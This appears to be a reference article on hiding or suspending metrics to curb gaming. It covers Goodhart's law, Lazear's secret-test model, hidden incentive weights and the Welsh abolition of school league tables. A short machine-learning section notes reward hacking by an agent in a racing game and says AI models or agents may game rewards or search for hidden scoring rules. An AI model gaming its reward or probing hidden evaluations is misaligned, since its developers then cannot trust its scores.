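# Withholding or Suspending Metrics to Limit Harmful Optimization

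## What it means to withhold a metric

Withholding a metric means hiding, delaying or coarsening all or part of a number so that someone cannot optimize against it. A metric is any number that people use to judge or steer a person, an organisation or an AI system, such as an exam mark, a sales figure or a model's score on a set of test questions. Most metrics are proxies for goals that are harder to measure. Gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, and withholding is one response to it. Suspension is a more drastic one, in which the evaluator stops computing, publishing or using the number, temporarily or permanently.

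Around 1970, private contractors came into schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, to teach children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. Time reported that more than 30 cities had experimented with paying outside specialists only if pupils learned more. The Texarkana contractors taught the answers to questions that would appear on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. If the contractors had not known the questions, they would have had to teach the subject, or at least something closer to it.

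### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied the evaluation of public programmes, used Texarkana as one of his examples. Campbell's law states that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more its use will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell also gave the census as an example of a statistic without this pressure. In Chicago, elaborate precautions surrounded the counting of votes and very few surrounded the census, yet people trusted the census more. He explained that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything.

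The British economist Charles Goodhart reached a similar point from monetary policy. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, describes how central banks in the early 1970s looked for a measure of the money supply that they could steer to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

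Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong. Even if a metric and its goal rise and fall together in past data, the policy with the highest expected score on the metric may not be the one expected to best achieve the goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point but adds that some proxies never become harmful and that stronger optimization does not always lower performance on the goal. Oliver Braganza, a neuroscientist interviewed in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), likewise holds that pressure pushes a measure away from its goal without necessarily making it useless. A firm whose internal performance indicators no longer reflected reality would make unusable products and fail, so its managers have a reason to keep the indicators accurate.

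Gaming a metric exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal, and some gap is hard to avoid. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces it to practical limits: a test can hold only so many questions, and evidence about long-term results arrives too late for decisions that people must make now.

### How pressure reaches a metric

Optimization pressure operates through a feedback loop in which someone acts, someone else scores the action, and the score leads to an adjustment. The pressure grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how often the loop repeats.

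*Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes one such loop at a company it calls Beta Corp., where managers tracked workers with a score named TechMetric. Workers with low scores could miss a promotion or be sent to remedial training. Workers found ways to inflate their scores, and were likely to win praise when the scores rose. Managers even told low scorers to seek advice from colleagues who were gaming the score heavily. Because the scores were relative, workers who refused to join in risked falling behind. Salaries and bonuses depended on sales, not TechMetric, so people had little motive to correct it. In Goodhart's account, authorities face the same temptation. They like to show that they have met the targets they set, and may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the results.

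Withholding can interrupt this loop before people act or after they are scored. People who do not know what counts cannot aim at it, and people who never learn their score cannot tell which of their changes raised it. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a classroom where students near the front tend to get better grades. If the teacher announces that seat position will count towards the grade, students have a reason to move forward that is unrelated to learning, and the grades become less informative. Keeping the rule secret reduces this distortion, but it only preserves whatever connection already existed between seats and learning, which was a poor basis for a grade to begin with.

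Hiding the number also does little when the adjustment happens through selection. Suppose a basketball coach secretly picks players by height. No player can game the choice, but among very tall people the best players are unlikely to be the very tallest, so the coach who selects hardest on height still ends up with the wrong team. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes over-optimization as using a metric to the point where further optimization is ineffective or harmful, which covers such cases. Braganza gives the example of peahens, which preferred males with large tails. Over many generations, tails grew until they harmed survival more than they helped mating, though no peacock had to know the rule or cheat. When selection causes the problem, the evaluator has to select less hard on the number or stop using it.

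### What, from whom and for how long

An evaluator can withhold the test items, the scoring rule, a person's own score, or the ranking. Ordinary exams hide the questions but publish the syllabus, so candidates can study the subject but not the specific questions. An evaluator can also show the tasks but hide the scoring rule, as when staff know that managers record both sales and complaints but not how much each counts. Hiding a person's own score removes feedback, so a candidate may know exactly what the test contained but not which answers earned marks. Telling competitors their own scores but not their ranking weakens the motive to beat a rival by one point, though they still have a motive to please a superior who sees the score.

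Who the metric is withheld from matters just as much. If a health ministry sends each hospital its own figures in private, the hospital can learn from them, but patients cannot use them to choose where to go and newspapers cannot publish a ranking. If the ministry publishes the figures but hides the formula, patients can compare hospitals, and the hospitals have a harder time gaming the figures. If one firm can see a score and its competitors cannot, that firm can still optimize for it and also gains an advantage over them.

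Whoever withholds a metric also has to decide how long to keep it secret. An exam board keeps a paper secret until the morning of the exam, and after that disclosing it does no harm. Other tests reuse the same questions for years, so their owners have to guard the questions until they retire them. Permanent secrecy gives the longest protection, but outsiders can never check whether the questions were fair or the marking was correct.

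Coarsening lies between showing a number and hiding it. The evaluator reports a rounder score, a broad grade or only a pass or fail, or reports less often. A whole-number mark from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7, bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. Changing a single answer and resubmitting will often change an exact mark, but usually not a pass or fail. Seven pass-or-fail results can in principle reveal as much as one exact mark, however, so coarsening slows the release of information without stopping it. It also shifts effort toward people near the cutoff. If the pass mark is 50, a school has a strong reason to drill a pupil who would score 48, but little reason to help one who would score 20 or 90.

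### Manheim's options and their costs

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), the journal version of the earlier paper, gives a longer list of ways to resist gaming, five of which are relevant to withholding and suspension. Manheim supports each with reasoning and examples but reports no trial comparing them, so the list is more useful for anticipating what can go wrong than for judging how well any of them works.

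**Secret metrics.** Participants know that someone will judge them but not exactly how, so they aim at the goal as they understand it. This works only if they do understand it. Pupils who don't know the subject of a test have no reason to study. Secrecy fails if people can guess the metric, if they can see the evaluator collecting the data, or if managers whose own standing depends on the results leak the details. It also weakens with use, because people learn something from each reward about what earns one. After a few rounds of bonuses, staff can compare who got one and work out the rule. Manheim concludes that a secret metric works best when the evaluator uses it once and then changes it, as examiners do by writing new tests each year. Manheim adds that even then, familiarity with the usual types of question gives some candidates an unfair advantage. Secrecy also reduces trust and perceived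 fairness, is sometimes illegal, and is poorly suited to jobs in which people need frequent feedback. Economists have also stated formal conditions under which it is worthwhile.

The terms of some incentives cannot be withheld. The French colonial government of Hanoi once paid residents a reward for every rat tail they delivered. According to Braganza in the University of Bonn interview, rats without tails were soon running through the city, presumably left alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. The government could not have kept the terms secret, because residents would not have hunted rats for a reward they did not know about.

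In **post hoc specification**, the evaluator picks the metric after everyone has acted, and can then detect gaming and ignore or punish it. However, evaluators may choose whatever measure justifies a decision they have already made. To guard against this, Manheim proposes announcing a pool of measures in advance and deciding afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them, preferably through an uninvolved third party. People then have less reason to game a measure, because it may be thrown out if they do. Some real and perceived unfairness remains, and feedback motivates less because it comes late.

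Under **randomization**, participants know the possible measures, but chance decides their weights. Suppose that drilling pupils for a reading test would earn a contractor 10 units of pay and take effort worth 6. If the reading test is certain to count, drilling nets 4. If a coin toss decides between reading and arithmetic, the expected pay falls to 5 and drilling loses 1. Teaching that improves both subjects still earns its full reward, but the expected reward for honest work on reading alone is also halved. Manheim objects that random weights fit the goal less well than chosen ones, that they make the scheme more confusing, and that people resent a system that pays differently for similar work.

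**Limiting a metric** means openly setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximize. Salespeople who get a bonus for hitting a target have less reason to steal credit or badger customers than those who earn more with every sale. The weakness is that people adjust their behaviour to the standard. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, and Manheim thinks crews may now work more than they did before anyone counted the hours. Standards also encourage complacency, because nobody gains by exceeding them, and people who would otherwise fall short still have a reason to cheat.

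Manheim advises abandoning measurement where a metric distorts behaviour more than it promotes the goal, while accepting that people tend not to manage what they do not measure. The 2023 paper usually recommends the milder step of keeping the measurement but dropping the reward. A firm that has stopped using performance figures to set bonuses can still use them to find strong employees who could mentor weak ones. This separation is hard to maintain. Researchers in Britain validated a phonics check for six-year-olds to spot children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

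### The same loop in machine learning

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. **Training** is the process of adjusting them. An algorithm runs the model on examples, scores its output and changes the numbers slightly to improve the score, then repeats this many times. The formula for that score is, in Braganza's words, "by definition a proxy measure" of what people want the system to do.

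Developers use **test data**, which they leave out of training, to check whether a model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. If test questions or answers get into the training data anyway, this is called **contamination**, and a high score may reflect only memory. A **holdout** is test data that is kept from the developers themselves. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models from different companies, and a **leaderboard** ranks the models by score, usually in public.

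In **reinforcement learning**, the training system assigns each of the model's actions a number called the reward, and the algorithm makes higher-reward actions more likely in future. The results can surprise the people who wrote the reward. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes an agent in a racing game that found a different way to score instead of going round the track as most human players would have.

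So two loops run at once. During training, the algorithm fits the model to the reward whether or not the model has any information about how the reward works. This is closer to the peahens than to Texarkana, because hiding the formula from the model does not stop the adjustment. Developers who do not want the model fitted to a number have to keep that number out of the reward altogether. A model that can reason about its own scoring may also game the reward as the contractors did. In the second, slower loop, developers read benchmark scores between training runs and change their data and methods in response. The owner of a benchmark can keep questions from developers much as an examiner keeps them from pupils, although every score returned reveals a little about the hidden questions.

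Every case of withholding a metric, in a school or an AI company, raises the questions of whether gaming fell and what useful effort or information was lost. Checking whether gaming fell requires an independent measure of the goal, such as a different test of the same pupils, because a gamed score looks the same as an honest one. To assess what was lost, evaluators need evidence about people who never gamed the metric, such as teachers who used the marks to plan lessons or parents who used them to choose a school.

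## Two economic models of secret tests and secret rewards

Stanford economist Edward Lazear modelled when an examiner should keep the content of a test secret. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled when an employer should hide how much each part of a job counts towards pay. In both models, secrecy can produce better or worse work than openness, depending on factors such as the size of the penalty and how burdensome the effort is.

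### Lazear's patrol model

*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) begins with a city that wants to stop drivers from speeding. The city has Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can patrol one mile. Speeding is worth V to a driver on each mile, and the fine is K. The city can either announce where the officers are or place them at random and keep their locations secret.

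If the city announces the locations, drivers know they will be fined for speeding on the G patrolled miles and not on the rest. As long as K is greater than V, they obey the limit on those G miles and speed on the other Z − G.

If the city keeps the locations secret, the chance of meeting an officer on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding there is K·G/Z. Every mile looks the same to the driver, who therefore obeys the limit everywhere if K·G/Z is at least V and speeds everywhere if it is less.

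Announcing is therefore better when K·G/Z < V < K. In that range, the fine deters drivers who are certain to be caught, but not those who might avoid it. Secrecy deters speeding only if there are at least V·Z/K officers. On 100 miles of road, with a fine 20 times the value of speeding for a mile, that means five officers. With four, secrecy deters nobody, whereas announcing their locations would stop speeding on four miles. Five officers in secret locations already deter everyone, so a sixth adds nothing.

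Lazear applies the same reasoning to tax audits. Suppose a tax form has 50 items with $100 due on each, the authority can audit five items, and the penalty for a false entry is $300, including the tax owed. If the authority announces the five items, a taxpayer reports only those honestly and pays $500. If it keeps them secret, the expected penalty is only $30 an item, so the taxpayer cheats on all 50 and pays $1,500 in penalties. Secrecy raises more money but deters no fraud, so the choice also depends on what the authority wants.

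### The same model applied to tests

In the version for schools, the syllabus has n topics and the exam has m questions, each on a different topic. V is now what a pupil gives up to learn a topic, and K is what the pupil loses by failing to answer a question, such as a lower chance of getting into a good college. A pupil who knows the questions in advance learns only those m topics, provided V is less than K. A pupil who does not know them expects to lose K·m/n for each topic left unlearned. This pupil learns the whole syllabus if K·m/n is more than V, and nothing if it is less.

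Suppose an exam tests 10 of the 100 topics on a syllabus, and learning each topic takes a pupil 1 unit of effort. If the questions are secret and each wrong answer carries a penalty equivalent to 20 units of effort, the pupil learns all 100 topics, because that takes 100 units while learning nothing brings a penalty of 200. If the penalty is only 5 per wrong answer, learning nothing brings a penalty of 50, so the pupil doesn't study. If the examiner announces the questions, the pupil learns exactly 10 topics in both cases. The pupil therefore learns more under secrecy when the penalty for a wrong answer is above 10, which is the effort of learning one topic multiplied by the number of syllabus topics per exam question.

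When the stakes are high, the pupil gets full marks whether or not the questions are secret, but learns the whole syllabus for a secret test and only a tenth of it for an announced one. Lazear studies only how tests motivate people, not their use in gathering information.

### Why Lazear announces the content to some learners

Now suppose a struggling pupil takes the high-stakes exam, and the effort of learning a topic is equivalent to a loss of 5. If the questions are secret, the expected loss from each unlearned topic is 2, so the pupil learns nothing. Announcing the questions makes the loss a certain 20 for each tested topic left unlearned, so the pupil learns the 10 topics on the exam.

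| Cost of learning a topic | Loss per wrong answer | Topics learned if questions are secret | Topics learned if questions are announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

This is why Lazear recommends telling people exactly what a test will contain when learning is costly for them. He thinks it explains why primary schools hand out the ten words for Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may learn only the general subject area of an exam. The argument also applies to unusually hard topics and to teachers in weak schools. It contradicts the common view that a good test must be unpredictable. The published version of the paper, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), states the general rule that incentives should be concentrated on people whose costs of action are high.

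Learning costs vary within any real class, so the result is less all-or-nothing. In one of Lazear's examples, costs range from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.5, and the exam again has 10 questions on 100 topics. If high costs are most common, pupils learn an average of 2.5 topics when they know the questions and 0.25 when they do not. If low costs are most common, they learn an average of 7.5 topics when they know the questions and 9.75 when they do not.

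The examiner can also announce a pool of topics without saying which ones will be tested. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol similarly announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. For the struggling pupil in the table, a pool of 39 topics raises the expected loss per topic to just over 5, so the pupil learns all 39. But a pupil with a cost of 1, who would have learned 100 topics under full secrecy, now learns only 39. The pool produces more learning in total if more than 61% of the class are struggling. Below that share, full secrecy produces more, but the struggling pupils learn nothing.

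Lazear assumes that learning one topic does not make another easier. He concedes that this is unrealistic, since calculus is easier after algebra. The calculation also leaves out people who would do some of the work anyway. In an extension of the model, some teachers enjoy teaching enough that even a small expected penalty gets them to cover most of the syllabus. A less predictable test works better for these teachers.

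### Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model of hidden weights

In Lazear's model, the examiner can test only some topics, but Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, show that secrecy can help even when an employer measures every task. They trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study a whole field if they could not know which part the examination would cover.

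In their model, an employee has two tasks. The employee could be a teacher of reading and arithmetic who finds one subject easier to teach, working for a school that does not know which. A unit of effort on the harder subject costs the teacher λ times as much as a unit on the easier one. The total cost is ½(a + λb)², where a is effort on the easier subject and b is effort on the harder one. The school sees a test result for each subject, which equals the teacher's effort on that subject plus random error. Because the school wants balanced teaching, its benefit is a weighted average of the two efforts, with weight δ on the smaller and 1 on the larger. If δ is greater than λ, an even split of effort is best for the school and the teacher taken together.

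Openly stated weights work badly here. If the school pays the same for results in both subjects, the teacher works only on the easier one, even if it is just 1% easier. To get both subjects taught, the school would have to pay λ times as much for the harder one, but it does not know which subject that is. Letting teachers choose between two contracts does not help, because a teacher who finds reading easier will pick the contract that pays more for reading and then teach nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts in which pay rises linearly with each result can get both types of teacher to work on both subjects.

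The alternative is to hide the weights. The school promises to toss a fair coin to decide which subject will count more, and the teacher chooses how to divide the work without knowing the outcome. The teacher earns β for each unit of results in the subject that wins the toss and k times β in the other, where k is less than 1.

Suppose β is 10 and k is 0, so that only one subject counts. Ignoring measurement error, a teacher who puts 8 units of effort into reading and 2 into arithmetic will earn either 80 or 20, an average of 50. A teacher who puts 5 into each will earn 50 for certain. A teacher who dislikes risk will accept some extra effort on the harder subject to make the pay more even.

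The model also gives the size of the remaining imbalance. An extra unit of pay is worth more to the teacher when pay turns out low. With the utility function that Ederer and colleagues use, it is worth exp(r·β·(a − b)) times as much after the unfavourable toss as after the favourable one, where r measures dislike of risk. The teacher moves effort to the harder subject until this ratio falls to λ, the relative cost of working on it. When k is 0 this gives

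a − b = ln λ / (r·β)

so the gap shrinks as the teacher's dislike of risk grows, as the rewards grow, or as the two subjects become closer in cost. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, a teacher whose r is 1 puts 71% of all effort into the easier subject, and one whose r is 4 puts in 55%. If r is below about 0.4, the teacher ignores the harder subject completely.

Hiding the weights also makes the teacher's pay riskier. Unless the teacher balances the two subjects perfectly, pay depends on the coin. Measurement error also affects pay more, because one unlucky set of results can decide the whole bonus. When both subjects count equally, their errors partly cancel. The school has to pay more on average to persuade a teacher to accept this risk. It can reduce the effect of measurement error by moving k closer to 1, but the weights then differ less, so the teacher has less reason to balance the work.

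### When hidden weights beat open ones

For every coin-toss scheme there is an open contract that calls forth the same total effort, weighted by its cost, and exposes the teacher to less risk. The school gains from the coin only if better balance is worth more than the extra pay. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is better under any of these conditions:

- The school knows which subject the teacher finds easier.
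- The teacher finds both equally easy, and the measurement errors in the two subjects are not perfectly correlated.
- The teacher does not dislike risk enough for the coin toss to produce work on both subjects.
- The school's desire for balance is no stronger than the teacher's preference for one subject (δ is no greater than λ).

They also prove that hidden weights work better than open ones in some extreme cases, provided the school values balance highly enough. One case is a teacher who only very slightly prefers one subject, and so needs little pressure to balance the two but would still neglect one under equal open weights. Another is a teacher who very strongly dislikes risk and whose results contain very little measurement error. Hidden weights also work better when the errors are tiny or almost perfectly correlated, because counting both subjects equally then does little to reduce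 risk. In all these cases the school does almost as well as if it knew the teacher's preference. The paper's numerical calculations give similar results for less extreme values.

These results depend on comparing the coin toss with simple open contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated open contract could give the teacher the same incentives at lower cost, but they reply that it would be hard to describe and understand. They cite an experiment in which people facing complex incentives made worse choices. The argument for hiding the weights therefore depends partly on the assumption that open rules have to be simple.

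The coin matters less, since in an earlier version of the paper the employer chose the weights after seeing the results, and employees balanced their efforts even more. An employer trying to save money will give the larger weight to the weaker result, so neglecting a task costs employees more. Manheim's objection to choosing a measure after the fact still applies here.

### Do people know the goal, and can they work out the rule?

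People in both models know everything that might count and how likely each item is to count, so they meet Manheim's condition that participants understand the goal. A pupil has the syllabus, and a teacher knows that a coin toss will decide whether reading or arithmetic counts. Lazear's threshold also depends on the perceived chance of detection, which may differ from the actual chance.

An experiment with checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India, shows how quickly those beliefs can change. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned some police stations to hold checkpoints at their best location and others to rotate among three locations. Where the checkpoints rotated, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Fixed checkpoints made no statistically significant difference to either. The accident figures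 covered each station's whole area, so they would include accidents involving drivers who had moved to another road, but they did not record who had been drinking. In a 2024 revision, Banerjee and colleagues add that police at rotating checkpoints kept catching about the same number of drunk drivers each night, while those at fixed checkpoints caught fewer over time. Drivers had learned where the fixed checkpoints were, so keeping them in one place had much the same effect as announcing them.

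The same revision estimates how the best policy depends on drivers' beliefs. Given what they believed at the start, the police should have run a 100-day campaign, long enough to convince drivers that officers were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood how intense the campaign was and how long it would last, 20 days would have been best, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road.

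Lazear's model covers a single test, but people who face the same hidden rule repeatedly can investigate it. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) models a worker with two tasks and a firm whose performance measure is more sensitive to one of them, though nobody knows which. A worker who skips a task without being noticed learns which one affects the measure less and can skip it again. The firm can make this knowledge useless by switching to a new measure. When the firm's promises of future bonuses are only moderately credible and switching is not too expensive, its best policy is to switch at random, before it has any sign of gaming. If workers mostly learn the rule just by doing the job, switching on a fixed timetable can be better.

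More frequent checks can also help people learn to evade them sooner. In Lazear's formula, extra inspectors only make secrecy more effective, but *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) found that frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones when Chile enforced a September ban on selling hake, an overfished species. The study varied the inspections at random and used undercover shoppers to try to buy the fish. Frequent inspections apparently worked less well because each visit taught vendors more about how to avoid a fine. Many stopped displaying the fish but still sold it from out of sight. Inspections on a predictable schedule also became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to other days.

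Higher stakes have a similar drawback. They help secrecy pass Lazear's threshold, but Lazear points out that they also give teachers and pupils more reason to find out what the test will contain. Past papers can be enough to show them. Lazear cites the education researcher Daniel Koretz's example of a test that always asked about regular polygons and never irregular ones, so pupils had no need to learn about irregular ones. AI agents may likewise search for a hidden scoring rule.

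Hidden weights work only if people dislike risk, but Lazear's secret tests don't need that assumption because his pupils compare average losses. A teacher who is indifferent to risk considers only average pay. The coin toss makes average pay equal for the two subjects, so the teacher works only on the easier one. Standard reinforcement learning also trains a model to increase its average reward, so randomly weighting two tasks would not by itself make the model balance them.

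## Wales stops publishing school league tables

From 1992 to 2001, the government published annual tables of exam results for secondary schools in England and Wales. Wales then stopped publishing them, while England carried on. The two countries had run almost identical school systems until then, so economists could use English schools to estimate how Welsh pupils would have done if the tables had continued.

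The results came from GCSEs, the exams pupils take in each subject at 16. The tables gave several figures for each school, but newspapers ranked schools by the percentage of pupils who got at least five GCSEs at grade C or better. Schools were funded per pupil, so a school that parents avoided would lose money.

Jane Davidson, the Welsh education minister, announced the end of the tables in July 2001. According to The Independent's *Wales rids its schools of league tables*, she said the tables burdened schools needlessly and no longer had the support of teachers or the public. Pupils had just taken that summer's exams, and their teachers had expected newspapers to publish the results in November.

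### What Wales withheld

Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) explain in *A natural experiment in school accountability* that very little else changed. Pupils sat the same exams and received their grades as before. Schools knew their own results, and local authorities still collected them and used them to question schools about their weaknesses. Inspectors in both countries still visited every school at least once in six years. Davidson expected schools to keep printing their results in their prospectuses, and in 2010 a Welsh government statistics website still carried figures for individual schools. Wales had withdrawn only the official tables that had let parents and journalists compare schools at a glance.

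After the tables stopped, only some schools published their results themselves. Burgess and colleagues checked 17 secondary schools in Cardiff and found that 12 had reported their latest five-GCSE figure on their website or in their annual report. The other five had significantly worse results than the local average.

### Difference-in-differences

GCSE results were rising in both Wales and England, so comparing Welsh results before and after 2001 would not reveal the effect of ending the tables. Comparing the two countries only after 2001 would not reveal it either, because they might have differed already. Burgess and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which deals with both problems by comparing the change in one country with the change in the other. They applied it to the average pupil's total GCSE points, where one point is one grade in one subject.

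| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wales | 38.64 | 42.22 | +3.58 |
| England | 38.68 | 44.46 | +5.78 |
| Difference in change | | | −2.20 |

Welsh pupils improved, but by 2.20 points less than English pupils. That difference is the effect of abolishing the tables if Welsh results would otherwise have risen as fast as English ones. Nobody can observe how Welsh pupils would have done with the tables still in place, so confidence in the estimate depends on how plausible that assumption is.

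The figures come from 193 Welsh schools and 193 English schools with similar results, poverty, funding and surroundings. "Before" means the 2000 and 2001 exams, and "after" means the exams from 2004 to 2008. Burgess and colleagues left out 2002 and 2003 because pupils taking exams in those years had chosen their courses before the announcement.

Their main estimate, which also allows for pupils' test scores at 14, school spending and other differences, puts the loss at 1.92 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 3.0. The press usually reported this as almost two GCSE grades per pupil per year. The loss is the total across all of a pupil's subjects, as if two Bs had become Cs, and does not build up from year to year. The share of pupils with five good grades was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The summary of the journal version, *A natural experiment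 in school accountability* (2013), adds that effectiveness fell "relative to England", which matters because Welsh results were still rising.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Results from neighbouring years tend to be similar, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is. When Burgess and colleagues guarded against this by averaging all the years before the change and all the years after it, the estimated loss fell to 1.2 grades but remained statistically significant. They also found that the loss varied by year, with none in 2004, 2.1 grades in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008.

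### Which schools fell behind

The loss was largest in schools whose pupils had the lowest test scores at 14.

| Schools grouped by pupils' scores at 14 | Change in GCSE grades per pupil | Change in share with five good GCSEs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3.2 | −7.3 percentage points |
| Second quarter | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| Third quarter | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Highest quarter | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

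Burgess and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped schools by poverty or by their position in the old tables. They suggest that losing the tables changed little for the best schools, because people already know which local schools are best and those schools usually have more applicants than places. The pattern resembles Lazear's advice to concentrate incentives on people who find learning difficult.

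Burgess and colleagues found no fall in segregation, either by poverty or by ability, after Wales stopped publishing the tables. A fall would have been expected if, as opponents had argued, the tables encouraged segregation because better-off parents could use them to find schools with few poor children.

Tables might put pressure on a school because parents can choose another one, or because its staff dislike appearing near the bottom. The loss was about the same everywhere, rather than larger where families had several schools nearby, which suggests that parents' choices were not the main source of pressure. *Models of governance of public services* (Bevan and Fasolo, 2013) concludes that reputation was responsible. It also cites an experiment in Wisconsin, in which researchers published a quality report on one group of hospitals, sent a second group its report privately, and gave a third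 group none. The hospitals in the public report made significantly more effort to improve than the other two groups, although patients did not move away from the low scorers. Organisations that receive their scores only in private, as Welsh schools continued to do, may therefore have much less motive to act on them.

### Were the English gains real?

The gap could also have opened because English schools went on gaming the tables while Welsh schools stopped. Burgess and colleagues tested this by comparing the effect of ending the tables on two measures: the five-GCSE figure, which newspapers used to rank schools, and average total points, which they didn't. If gaming explained the gap, the effect on the five-GCSE figure should have been much larger, but the two effects were almost the same size relative to the usual variation between schools.

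The estimates are good evidence that the fall in results did not come merely from schools ending one kind of gaming. Suppose a school with 200 pupils in the exam year coaches ten who have four good grades and a D, and raises each D to a C. Its five-GCSE figure rises by 5 percentage points, which improves its position in the tables, but its average total rises by only 0.05 of a grade. If Welsh schools had merely stopped doing this, a fall of 3.4 percentage points would have come with a loss of about 0.03 grades per pupil. The estimated loss was more than 50 times as large.

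The test is much weaker against gaming that raises both figures. Schools could do this by entering pupils for vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs in both the tables and the points total. England introduced new versions of these qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007. The gap between the countries was widest in 2006, when only England had the new versions, but it was still 2.0 grades in 2008, when both did. In 2006 these qualifications supplied 4.3% of the points of an English pupil of middling ability, or about 2 points out of 45. Even if Welsh pupils had taken none, the qualifications would explain only about half of that year's gap for such a pupil. Burgess and colleagues had no Welsh figures for comparison.

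The British government came to see these qualifications as a problem. After a 2011 review by Alison Wolf of King's College London, it narrowed the list that counted in the English tables, according to Full Fact's *Why reforms to school league tables have caused such controversy*. It wanted to stop schools from steering pupils towards easier courses that improved the school's ranking but did little for the pupils' later studies or job prospects.

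Both of the study's measures also come from the same exams, so they can't distinguish better teaching of a subject from better preparation for its exam. That would require a separate test with low stakes for schools, and the closest is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Wales did badly in the PISA results published in 2007 and fell further behind the rest of the UK in 2010, but neither set shows how Wales compared before it dropped the tables.

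### What else changed

Burgess and colleagues looked for other events that could have caused the gap. English primary schools had introduced a daily literacy hour in 1998, and the first pupils affected by it took their GCSEs in 2004. But the estimate already allows for what pupils had achieved by 14, so the literacy hour could explain the gap only if it sped up their progress after that age, years after they had left primary school. Wales also ended its national tests for 11- and 14-year-olds in the mid-2000s, according to the education magazine Tes, but only the last group in the study missed the tests at 14, and the gap had appeared well before then. Few families moved their children to private schools or across the border.

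Wales's new, more cooperative approach to public services may also have slowed progress in all its schools. Wales had never published tables for primary schools, so Burgess and colleagues used those schools as a further comparison. Welsh primary schools improved relative to English ones, which counts against a general slowdown. This check is not very strong, because it relies on teachers' assessments for the later years, and teachers in the two countries may have marked differently.

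Teaching unions called the method flawed. In Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*, Chris Keates of the NASUWT union complained that the study had failed to account for differences in local authority funding and in efforts to help struggling schools. The estimate does account for school spending, but it includes no direct measure of those efforts.

Warwick Mansell, who had written a book criticising England's reliance on testing, made a more detailed case in *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* (Tes, 2010). He pointed out that English schools also faced inspections driven by exam data, direct pressure from government and performance pay, any of which could have raised results. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of any pressure that stayed the same, but if England increased these pressures after 2001 and Wales did not, the study would wrongly attribute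 their effect to the tables. Burgess and colleagues found no major difference between the two countries' inspection systems, but they could not examine every policy, and Mansell noted that England changed its policies constantly during that decade.

Mansell mainly objected that Burgess and colleagues used exam results to judge whether schools had improved. They acknowledge having no data on schools' wider aims or teachers' morale. If Welsh teachers used their new freedom to teach more broadly, the study would have recorded the loss in grades but not any benefit from the broader teaching.

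### The same comparison for hospitals

Hospitals offer a similar comparison, since England introduced a public ranking and Wales did not. In *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?*, Bevan and Wilson (2013) found that reported performance was worse in Wales for both schools and hospitals.

From 2001 to 2005, England rated every hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) from zero to three stars. Most of the key targets concerned waiting times. Twelve trusts received no stars in the first year, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Wales also set waiting-time targets but did not rank hospitals, and it let some trusts miss the targets and did not tell the public.

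*Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares waiting lists in England and Wales from 1999 to 2006. It estimates that England's targets eliminated waits of more than a year at a typical trust. By March 2003, hardly anyone on the list in England had officially waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 16% in Wales.

Some of this came at the expense of other patients. University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* says that hospitals concentrated each year on patients about to breach a target and left people who had waited much less time waiting. Besley and colleagues found that the number waiting between three and nine months rose after the early targets. Without that increase, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

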